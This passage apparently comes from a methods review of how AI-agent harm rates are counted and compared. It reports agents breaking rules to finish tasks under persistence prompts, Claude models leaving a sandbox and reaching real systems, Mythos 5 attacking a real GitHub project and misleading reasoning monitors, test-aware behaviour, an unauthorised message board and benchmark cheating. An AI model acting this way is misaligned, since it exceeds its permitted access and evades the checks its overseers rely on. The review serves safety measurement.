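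That shortfall is small, but the simulations drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, and rare violations are much harder to handle. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no violation. The usual interval is then 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so this method can capture the true rate in at most 63% of such tests.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval instead. The Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is:

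$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Episodes with a violation | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 56% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 40 of 100 | 30.4% to 49.6% | 30.9% to 49.8% |

The choice of interval makes little difference for B's 40 violations but a large one for the other two rows. D'Oro and colleagues found that, with three runs per version of a task, the usual interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time. Most versions had success rates near 0% or 100%, so all three runs usually gave the same result and the interval had zero width.

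The Wilson interval assumes independent observations, so it does not account for clustered steps. Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap do not fully solve this problem either when data are scarce. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered datasets, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own rate produced reliable intervals. Miller's formula needs many clusters, and 20 episodes of 500 steps are only 20 clusters. An evaluator with few episodes can avoid this problem by running each task once, giving each episode a single yes/no label and using the Wilson interval for the per-episode rate.

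### No violations

When an evaluation finds no violations, the useful figure is an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate per episode is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent commits no violations in 300 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 1%. The rate is therefore probably below 1% on tasks like those in the test, but this doesn't show that the agent is safe.

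It may be tempting to count the 300 episodes as 15,000 clean steps, which gives a bound of 0.02% per step. But an agent with a 0.02% risk at each of 50 steps has a risk of about 1% per episode, the same as before. The two calculations are equivalent:

$$(1-p)^{15{,}000} = \left[(1-p)^{50}\right]^{300}$$

Counting steps adds no evidence about episodes and assumes that the steps are independent. If 1% of an agent's episodes contained ten violations each, its per-step rate would be 0.2%, ten times the upper bound calculated under that assumption. The agent would still have about a 5% chance of producing 300 episodes without a violation.

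If only 50 of the 300 episodes contain an opportunity for a violation, the bound for those episodes rises to 5.8%. Repeated runs of the same task also weaken the bound. If the 300 episodes came from 60 tasks with five runs each, and every task always gave the same result, the bound for new tasks would be about 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 clean cases. By the same formula, ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 and 0.01% about 30,000.

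Kaur also compares an agent with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. A test of 520 independent cases is about 14 times as likely to find no violations at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely to find none at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether a safeguard has halved a very rare harm. A single reproduced violation shows that the agent is capable of it, which no number of clean runs can rule out.

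Zero counts also complicate comparisons. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small models that decide whether to carry out requests such as deleting a file. In one condition, the model had already correctly approved a similar item whose restriction had been lifted. In the control, the earlier item was ordinary. Google's Gemma-4-E4B then wrongly approved a restricted item in 58 of 1,536 episodes in the first condition and none of 1,536 in the control.

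This evidence is weaker than it looks because the episodes came from only 48 clusters. The bootstrap interval for the increase was 0.9 to 7.4 percentage points, which is too optimistic because the control condition had no violations, so every resample of it has none either. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two conditions within each cluster, gave a p-value of 0.058. We would expect about that value if all 58 violations came from five clusters, since five clusters would all differ in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. Tian and colleagues therefore relied on a repeat of the experiment for this model.

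### Repeated runs

If an agent breaks a rule in 5% of its runs on a task, a single run has a 95% chance of containing no violation, and ten runs have a 40% chance of containing at least one. One run per task still gives an unbiased estimate of the average violation rate across many tasks, but it cannot show whether the agent has a small chance of breaking the rule on every task or a large chance on a few.

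The average can be wrong if the evaluator uses *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Deployed agents usually choose with some randomness, so they can take paths that a greedy run never shows. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches for such paths. On 16 test prompts where four models had all behaved safely with greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88 out of 1, so the search had found unsafe paths.

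In the experiments, the score is the share of explored paths that a judge considered safe, and the search is designed to favour branches that look dangerous. The result therefore does not mean that the model had a 12% chance of behaving unsafely. Searching is a good way to find out whether a violation is possible, but ordinary repeated runs are better for estimating how often it happens.

Repeated runs also allow the evaluator to estimate a different quantity. If $p_i$ is the chance of a violation in one run of task $i$, then:

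$$\text{one-attempt rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i \qquad\qquad \text{any-of-}k\text{ rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The one-attempt rate is the expected per-episode rate. The any-of-$k$ rate matters when someone can keep trying, for example by resending a refused request. It never falls as $k$ increases, so an evaluator who runs each task five times and marks it unsafe if any run has a violation should not compare the result with another agent's single-run rate.

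Tian and colleagues' results show why the evaluator cannot calculate the any-of-$k$ rate from the average alone. The table gives the estimated chance of at least one wrong approval.

| Model and condition | One request | Same item, ten requests | Ten different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5, control | 5.5% | 26.5% | 43.0% |
| Nemotron-3.5, after a correct approval | 52.9% | 81.9% | 99.9% |
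| Qwen3.5-4B, after a correct approval | 30.2% | 43.4% | 97.3% |

The values in the last column match what the conversion formula gives for the one-request rate. The formula overstates the risk of resending the same request, as it does for tasks of unequal risk, because the models approved some restricted items often and others rarely.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more tasks and more runs per task. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the design effect to this choice, with $m$ as the number of runs per task. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, five runs on each of 100 tasks carry as much information as about 167 independent runs, compared with 500 for one run on each of 500 tasks. Adding tasks is therefore better for estimating an average harm rate, but repeated runs are better for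 finding tasks with an occasional violation and are necessary for estimating the any-of-$k$ rate.

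## When the choice changes which agent looks safer

Agent A has the lower per-episode harm rate and agent B has the lower per-step rate. An evaluator can use a simple condition to determine when the two rates will rank agents differently. Some real agents meet this condition, but in the evaluations where the rankings can be compared, most pairs of agents rank the same way under both rates.

### The condition for a reversal

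An agent's per-step rate equals its violations per episode, $v$, divided by its mean episode length, $L$. If A commits fewer violations per episode than B, A still has the higher per-step rate whenever:

$$\frac{L_B}{L_A} > \frac{v_B}{v_A}$$

B commits 2.5 times as many violations per episode as A, but its episodes are five times as long, so B looks safer per step. If B committed the same number of violations in episodes of 20 steps, its per-step rate would be 2.5%, and A would look safer on both measures. If B's episodes lasted 25 steps, their per-step rates would be equal.

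The same condition applies to other denominators if $L$ is instead the mean number of opportunities per episode or the share of tasks completed. B has 2.5 times as many opportunities as A, so their rates per opportunity are equal. B also completes 3.2 times as many tasks, so the order reverses again when violations are counted per completed task.

The per-episode rate, $q$, ignores repeated violations, so it needs one more quantity. If an episode with any violations contains $m$ of them on average, then $v = qm$ and:

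$$\text{per-step rate} = \frac{qm}{L}$$

The per-episode rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. Suppose agent A commits one violation in each of 20% of its 10-step episodes, agent B averages 1.25 violations in 40% of its 50-step episodes, and neither commits any in its other episodes. A has the lower per-episode rate, but B has the lower per-step rate, at 1% (40% × 1.25/50) compared with 2% for A (20% × 1/10). Two agents can also rank differently on the per-episode rate and the average number of violations per episode, even if their episodes are equally long. An agent that commits five violations in each of 10% of its episodes, and none in the rest, averages 0.5 per episode. An agent that commits one violation in each of 20% of its episodes has twice the per-episode rate but averages only 0.2 violations per episode.

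Reversals are most likely between agents with similar numbers of violations. If one agent commits 10% more violations per episode than another, a modest difference in episode length can reverse their order, but no plausible difference in length would reverse a 100-fold gap.

### Instructions to keep working

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 openly available models on office tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking a rule. In one of the 97 scenarios, a payment needs two signatures and has only one. The agent can stop and report the problem, or it can release the payment through an option meant for other situations. Each scenario has one version in which the rule appears only in an internal document and another in which the user states it in the request. A program checks the tool logs and the final state of the systems, and gives each run one verdict.

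Every task was run with and without "persistence", a feature of the harness (the software around the model). In persistent runs, the harness gives the agent an instruction at the start to continue until the task is done. If the agent stops early, the harness prompts it to continue, up to six times, with a notice that the message does not come from the user.

| | Without persistence | With persistence |
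|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke a rule in a document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Runs that broke a rule stated by the user | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe runs, both versions together | 18% | 26% |
| Median tool calls per run | 22 | 41 |
| Unsafe runs per 100 tool calls | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The third and fifth rows are calculations from the published figures. Persistence multiplied the share of unsafe runs by 1.4 and the number of tool calls by 1.9, so it appears to reduce safety when measured per run but improve it when measured per call. The per-run figure is the better measure of safety, because the agents attempted the same tasks and broke rules in more of them with persistence. The per-call figure is also rough, since it uses medians and counts an unsafe run once however many violations it contains.

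The same calculation reverses some comparisons between models. With persistence, Muse Glimmer 30B broke a rule in 46% of its runs and Gemma 4 12B in 42%. But Muse Glimmer's median run took 53 calls and Gemma's took 24.5, so Muse Glimmer had half as many unsafe runs per 100 calls (0.86 compared with 1.73).

Only three of the 66 pairs of models swap places in this way. In each of them, the two models' shares of unsafe runs differ by at most five percentage points, a gap that could be due to chance. The other pairs keep their order mainly because the share of unsafe runs varies much more across models (by a factor of about 100, from 0.5% to 53%) than the median number of calls does (by a factor of three).

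The harness can also change which of two models ranks as safer, even when the measure stays the same. Without persistence, Gemma 4 31B had a slightly higher violation rate for rules in documents (66.0%) than gpt-oss-120b (64.9%). With persistence, gpt-oss-120b had a clearly higher rate (89.7%) than Gemma 4 31B (80.9%). Evaluators are therefore comparing combinations of model and harness, and a ranking from one harness may not hold in another.

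The position of the rule mattered even more. Without persistence, Gemma 4 31B had the highest violation rate of all 12 models when the rules were in documents, but when the user stated the same rules, its rate was 1.5%, lower than that of five other models.

Lee and colleagues also examined how persistence adds violations. In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the persistent run. Half of these violations came before the harness had sent any reminder, so the initial instructions were enough to cause them. In a separate test, when an agent stopped, the harness sent only the automated notice and did not tell it to continue. In 23 of 24 comparisons, violation rates did not differ significantly from those without persistence. The instruction to keep going therefore seems to matter more than the extra turn.

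In these tasks, stopping early is the only way to follow the rule. A persistent harness keeps the agent working when it would otherwise have stopped safely. This effect would probably be smaller in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a task without breaking a rule.

### Episodes and opportunities in robot tests

Huang and colleagues, who developed the resetting monitor, used it to test seven robot policies in simulation, with 50 runs per task. All seven attempted 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO, and five also attempted 50 kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365. The rules cover eight categories of harm.

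Ranking the policies per episode or per opportunity gave the same order in both simulators. None of the 31 pairs of policies reversed (10 pairs from the five policies in RoboCasa365 and 21 from the seven in LIBERO). This result is slightly less certain because the chart of the two rankings labels the per-episode measure as the percentage of "violated instances", a phrase the paper uses elsewhere for single rules within an episode. The ranking may therefore not use the share of whole episodes with a violation.

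In LIBERO, the more successful policies broke rules at a smaller share of their opportunities ($r = -0.99$). They also tended to have fewer opportunities per episode, because a failing robot keeps retrying its grasp and bumping into things. Both differences lower the number of violations per episode, so the two measures favour the same policies.

A reversal was more likely in RoboCasa365, where the more successful policies tended to break rules in a larger share of their opportunities to do so ($r = 0.66$). With only five policies, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

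The order of the harm categories did change with the measure:

- **By number of violations**, collisions and other unsafe contact came first in RoboCasa365. They had between 8.3 and 18.8 opportunities per episode, compared with 1.5 to 2.2 for releasing an object unstably.
- **Per opportunity**, unsafe contact was about as common as unstable releases and starting an action in unsafe conditions.
- **By duration**, cross-contamination came first, because it continues until the robot cleans up. The tasks themselves introduce the contamination, so this reflects the choice of tasks more than the behaviour of the policies.

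A developer who wants to reduce the total number of violations should start with unsafe contact, but the rates per opportunity show which rules the robot follows least reliably. A yes/no label per episode would undercount collisions, because in RoboCasa365 episodes where the robot broke the contact rule, it did so an average of 3.1 to 4.5 times. In most other categories the average was exactly one.

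Longer tasks also look better or worse depending on the measure. In RoboCasa365, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 12% for single-action tasks to 60% for the longest ones. The per-opportunity rate also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075, so having more opportunities doesn't fully explain the increase. The time spent in violation per opportunity fell, but this may be partly because Huang and colleagues express that time as a percentage of the episode. A two-second violation takes up 10% of a 20-second episode but only 2% of a 100-second one.

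The measures disagree most clearly across three versions of one policy, GR00T N1.5. One was trained on a broad collection of robot data, another on demonstrations of the target tasks, and the third on both in turn. All three attempted the same 50 kitchen tasks. The table shows the change from the least successful version to the most successful.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | From 17.8% to 54.7% |
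| Violations per opportunity | Little change, between 0.049 and 0.055 in all versions |
| Violations per episode | About 26% lower |
| Violations per completed task | About 76% lower |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. Violations per episode fell because the most successful version had 26% fewer opportunities for a violation, while its reliability at each opportunity hardly changed. Depending on the measure, a developer could truthfully report that the new training had no effect on safety, reduced violations by a quarter, or reduced them by three quarters.

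The stable per-opportunity rate also hides changes in individual categories. Unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, but failures to get an object or liquid into its container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Neither change affected the pooled rate much, because 88% of opportunities concerned unsafe contact or the conditions for starting an action, and the rates for those categories stayed flat.

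### Similar averages with different spreads

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares how different agents' violations are distributed across episodes of Craftax, a survival game. The agents learn by trial and error to earn a high score, and are not language models. In one test, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counts as a violation, although it is an easy way to get food.

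The table compares three agents that differ in how the researchers discouraged killing during training. The first received credit for its score only in episodes with at most one violation. For the second, the training software adjusted the penalty to keep the average at or below half a violation per episode. The third received a fixed, fairly small penalty for each violation. Each row is based on about 2,400 episodes per agent.

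| | Limit per episode | Limit on the average | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Violations per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 56% | 48% | 76% |
| Episodes with more than one violation | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The first two agents have almost the same score and per-step rate. The agent with a limit on the average has the lower per-episode rate, but the agent with a limit per episode is less likely to commit more than one violation. Which one looks safer therefore depends on whether an evaluator counts all episodes with a violation or only those with more than one.

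Singh and colleagues favour the limit per episode, arguing that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. This is a good reason not to offset bad episodes with clean ones, but it doesn't show that two killings in one episode are worse than one killing in each of two episodes. If every killing is equally bad, only the total matters, and the agent with a limit on the average does slightly better. The limit per episode is preferable if a second violation in the same episode does more harm than the first, for example because a customer will forgive one mistake but not two.

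The agent with a fixed penalty has by far the worst episodes, but much of the difference comes from its higher average, since it also commits nearly twice as many violations per step. When the researchers claim that their methods look alike on average, they are referring to the overall trade-off between score and violations, not to these three agents.

In a second test, cutting too much wood counted as a violation, and the gap was much larger. At a similar score, the agent with a limit per episode committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for an agent with a limit on the average. This evidence is less secure because one of the test's training runs failed.

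The number of violations in an unsafe episode can also vary with an agent's circumstances. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) put six models into a simulated workplace and varied three influences on them. A supervisor could press the agent to skip checks, other agents could encourage shortcuts, and the agent's memory could contain hostile or reckless notes. They ran each model once on each of 210 tasks under each of 16 combinations of these influences.

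The share of episodes with an unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. The fall also appears in comparisons of the same models on the same tasks. Adding the third influence to any of the three possible pairs lowered the rate by 7 to 11 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues also counted the separate disclosures in each unsafe episode. The mean was highest when two or three influences were adverse, but they pooled these cases, so the published figures don't show which led to more disclosures per episode overall. If unsafe episodes with all three adverse influences contained about 20% more disclosures than those with two, the mean across all episodes, safe and unsafe, would be the same for both. If the difference were larger, the combination of all three would be the most harmful by number of disclosures, even though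 fewer episodes contained a disclosure than with two.

### Different benchmarks

Two evaluations can also disagree because they test different behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model decides whether recorded trajectories are safe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful requests. The table shows the highest-scoring model in each column, where higher scores are safer.

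| Model | R-Judge, safe trajectories recognised | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Its high AgentHarm score may partly reflect a lack of ability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

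The choice of metric within a benchmark can also change which model ranks first. On R-Judge, o3-mini was best at recognising safe trajectories, but DeepSeek-V3 had the highest balanced accuracy, which also measures how well a model recognises unsafe ones.

The choice of models can create a spurious pattern. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off: models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly on R-Judge (rank correlation −0.64). With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

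Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour and tested 12 models on four of them. They measured agreement between the four rankings of the models using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if the models' average ranks are equal. The result was 0.10 ($p = 0.94$), below the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. The test was small, but it provides no sign that the benchmarks measure a common quality called safety.

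These benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, since an agent can refuse harmful requests and still follow hidden instructions. If two reports use different benchmarks and rank the same agents differently, the difference may have nothing to do with whether they count violations per step or per episode. To isolate the effect of the counting unit, an evaluator has to calculate both rates from the same logs.

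### How often reversals happen

Few studies publish enough data to check every pair of agents, but two that do suggest that reversals are uncommon. In one, none of the 31 pairs of robot policies reversed order between per-episode and per-opportunity rates. In the other, three of the 66 pairs of language models reversed order when unsafe runs were divided by the number of tool calls instead of the number of runs.

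These counts probably understate the risk of a reversal for someone choosing an agent. Most of the 66 pairs compare models with very different violation rates, but a buyer usually chooses between agents that seem about equally safe. All three reversals came from pairs with similar rates.

Other documented reversals involve single comparisons:

| Agents | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
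| Game agents tested by Singh and colleagues | Episodes with at least one violation | Episodes with more than one violation |
| Robot policies tested by Fan and colleagues | Episodes with a violation | Severity of the worst violation |
| Phone agents tested by Tang and colleagues | Unsafe share of all moments | Unsafe share of useful actions |
| Web agents tested by Levy and colleagues | Violation-free completions among all tasks | Violation-free completions among completed tasks |

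These cases establish that reversals occur in real evaluations, but not how often, because nobody chose them as a representative sample.

Most of the evidence for other kinds of reversal comes from constructed examples. Showing a reversal like the one between agents A and B in real data would require exact counts of violations and steps for the same episodes, but the closest published case, Muse Glimmer and Gemma, relies on median numbers of calls. The harm-rate reversals between micro and macro averages and those caused by Simpson's paradox are also constructed, although real data on safety judges and coding agents contain similar reversals. The arithmetic proves that these reversals are possible for harm rates, but not that they are common.

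## Reading published rates and reporting new ones

Most readers see a harm rate without the logs behind it. To interpret it, they need to know what the numerator and denominator count, how many steps the agent could take, and how the evaluator chose the cases.

### Anthropic's sandbox test

A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps an agent away from systems it should not touch. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The rates below come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the last column converts them to scenario counts.

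| Model | Scenarios with a violation | Approximate number out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |

These are per-episode rates if each model ran each scenario once. Help Net Security does not give the step budget, which matters because a model with more steps has more time to look for a way out.

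The choice of scenarios matters most in interpreting Mythos 5.2's 3.1% violation rate. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by leaving the sandbox, so the test mainly measures what a model does when obeying the rule means failing the task. Even if all of Mythos 5.2's violations occurred in those scenarios, it broke the rule in fewer than 6.2% of them, since they make up more than half of the test. The 3.1% is not an estimate for ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish without leaving the sandbox.

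Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all of them faced the same kind of test. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, too small to show that either model is safer.

Mythos 5.2's outputs also express suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. cheema (2026) criticises the company in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* for giving little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In a separate set of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of the test had shaped a choice in 43% of cases for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 are almost equal on this measure but have very different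 sandbox rates (3.3% and 21%), so awareness alone probably does not explain the improvement. This evidence is indirect because the awareness figures and the sandbox rates come from different tests.

A model's harm rate may also differ from that of a product built on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the same underlying model as Mythos, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that could block some of the actions the model attempts.

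### Runs that are both correct and safe

Some evaluations combine safety with task success in one figure. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes a joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes. Each institute wrote six scenarios of routine work, such as onboarding an employee or handling a refund, and ran all twelve in its own software. Three unnamed models attempted every scenario ten times. The study labels them A, B and C, but they appear here as X, Y and Z to avoid confusion with agents A and B.

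A language model judged each run against a list of criteria for correctness and safety. These are Singapore's results on its own six scenarios, with 60 runs per model:

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every correctness criterion | 38.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Runs that met every safety criterion | 51.7% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Runs that met both | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
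| Safety criteria met, all runs pooled | 85.2% | 100% | 86.9% |

Y met every safety criterion in every run. Subtracting its figure in the third row from 100% gives 41.7%, which is the share of runs that fell short on correctness, not the share that were unsafe. X broke at least one safety criterion in 48.3% of its runs, although it met 85.2% of the criteria overall. Almost five safety criteria applied in an average run, so occasional failures affected many runs.

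Baek and colleagues report 80.0% for X in the last row, but the counts beside it, 242 of 284, give 85.2%. Readers can spot the error only because the paper includes the counts.

On the same six scenarios, Y's share of runs that were both correct and safe was 58.3% in Singapore and 35.0% in Korea. Its share of fully safe runs was nearly the same, at 100% and 98.3%, so the gap comes from correctness. The institutes simulated the user and the tools differently. Singapore also limited runs to 60 steps and Korea to 150 messages. These limits are not directly comparable because one step can produce several messages.

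The denominators vary too. Singapore left out runs that hit its limit, which removed 17 of 180 runs on the Korean scenarios. Of Y's 55 remaining runs, 20 (36.4%) were correct and safe. Counting Y's five excluded runs as failures lowers the rate to 33.3%, which is the better figure for someone who needs finished work.

If an agent never took the action that a safety criterion concerned, the judge marked the criterion "not applicable". The judge marked 19.1% of Z's safety criteria this way when Korea ran its own scenarios. In ten of Z's 60 runs of those scenarios, no safety criterion applied. Baek and colleagues therefore calculate the share of fully safe runs from the other 50 (38.0%), but the share of runs that were both correct and safe from all 60 (18.3%). They report the "not applicable" share so that readers do not mistake an agent that failed early for a safe one.

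### Why incident counts do not give a failure rate

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth incident among them. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

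The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* gives the exact size of the first scan, 141,006 runs, and says that six runs lay behind the first three incidents. Four of these were runs of the same test by Claude Opus 4.7. A reader could therefore calculate at least four "rates":

| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
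| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| 7 runs | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

None of these is a failure rate. The wider search lowers the result by a factor of about 2,500, although the models' behaviour is unchanged, because it adds many transcripts in which a comparable incident was unlikely or impossible. Its transcripts also include subagent logs, so one run can produce several transcripts. Dividing all four incidents by 141,006 would also be wrong, because the fourth came from outside that set.

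To estimate how a model behaves when it has the opportunity, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates are consistent with the six runs in 141,006, because the exercise puts the model in a situation that may rarely arise. The simulation may also differ from the real incidents in ways that affect the model's behavior.

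Some replays start even closer to the violation. In another incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Like a hazard, the 83% is conditional on the episode having reached that point, and it does not measure how often episodes get there.

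A single outcome can also mislead. In one of the first three incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode, the model usually continued the attack.

Incident counts also depend on detection. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitors to classify the environment as simulated. Detection can also be slow. Bouke describes an 18 June 2026 incident involving an Australian government portal. The developer detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, so a count made in July would have left it out.

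### How disclosure shapes incident records

Public collections of incidents are also skewed by what people choose to disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of agent-related events and separates cases in which someone was harmed from demonstrations that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
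| Attacks in real use, and failures with no attacker | 202 | 179 (89%) |
| Reports of vulnerabilities, and research demonstrations | 285 | 5 (2%) |
| All records | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% mainly reflects how many records came from each source. If researchers published another 285 reports and demonstrations with the same share of real harm as the existing ones, the overall share would fall to 24%, even if agents in use caused as much harm as before.

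One prolific publisher can lower a harm rate. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. Removing the 75 records from the largest source, a website called embracethered.com, raises the share to 31%, because none of them involved real harm.

The registry also counts in different units from an evaluator. Kumar and colleagues merge several reports of one event into a single record, and may do the same for a campaign with many victims. They state that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs produced no report. It is more useful for checking what a benchmark leaves out. For example, it contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, whereas all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark involve one.

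### From a test rate to expected harm

An operator who wants to know how much harm an agent will do has to combine a test rate with the expected volume of work. Let $M$ be the number of tasks, $o$ the mean number of opportunities per task, $a$ the chance that the agent attempts a violation at an opportunity, and $b$ the chance that an attempt takes effect. Then:

$$\text{expected violations} = M \times o \times a \times b$$

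Agent B had 2.5 opportunities per task, and violations took effect at 20% of them ($a \times b$). If a company gives B 10,000 tasks like those in the test, it should expect about 5,000 violations. The 95% confidence interval for this expected number is roughly 3,700 to 6,300. Multiplying the expected number of violations by the average harm per violation gives the expected harm.

That interval covers only chance variation in the test. A difference between the test and the company's work can matter much more:

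| What must match | Example of a difference | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tasks contain 5 opportunities instead of 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Tools | The email tool rejects outside addresses, which prevents 40% of violations | 3,000 |
| Task mix | 60% of tasks only involve reading files and present no opportunity | 2,000 |
| Human approval | An employee reviews risky actions and stops 80% of violations | 1,000 |

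If all four differences apply and do not affect one another, the company should expect 480 violations. But they may interact. For example, an employee who must approve hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them carefully, and a blocked agent may try another route.

OpenAI's agents built an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and their use of it shows how much the task mix can matter. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If the same ratio applied to violations, reducing the share of unsolved tasks from 22% to 1% would cut the overall rate by a factor of nearly eight. The ratio may partly reflect longer runs on unsolved tasks, since it counts tasks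 and not attempts.

The option to ask a person for help can matter as much. Bouke cites the benchmark *ImpossibleBench*, in which the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for human attention lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks, so a test without that option would be a poor guide to how a product with it behaves.

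Suppose an operator runs 10,000 tasks, only 1% of them are impossible to complete inside the sandbox, and Mythos 5.2 never leaves the sandbox on the others. Applying the 6.2% bound to those 100 tasks gives at most about six violations, whereas multiplying the model's sandbox rate by all 10,000 tasks would give 310. A stronger sandbox would lower the number further, but the model could do worse in use if it behaved better in the test because it suspected it was being tested.

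A developer that monitors a model's traffic can measure a rate more directly. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions, all aimed at completing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output from the model, so this is close to a per-step rate. A million sessions of 50 completions each could still include up to 5,000 completions with such actions, affecting up to 0.5% of sessions. The figure covers only actions that the monitoring detected.

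### What published evaluations leave out

Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. The audit covered whether each records what a reader needs to estimate how risk builds up during an episode, using the competing-hazards model.

| What the evaluation records or releases | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
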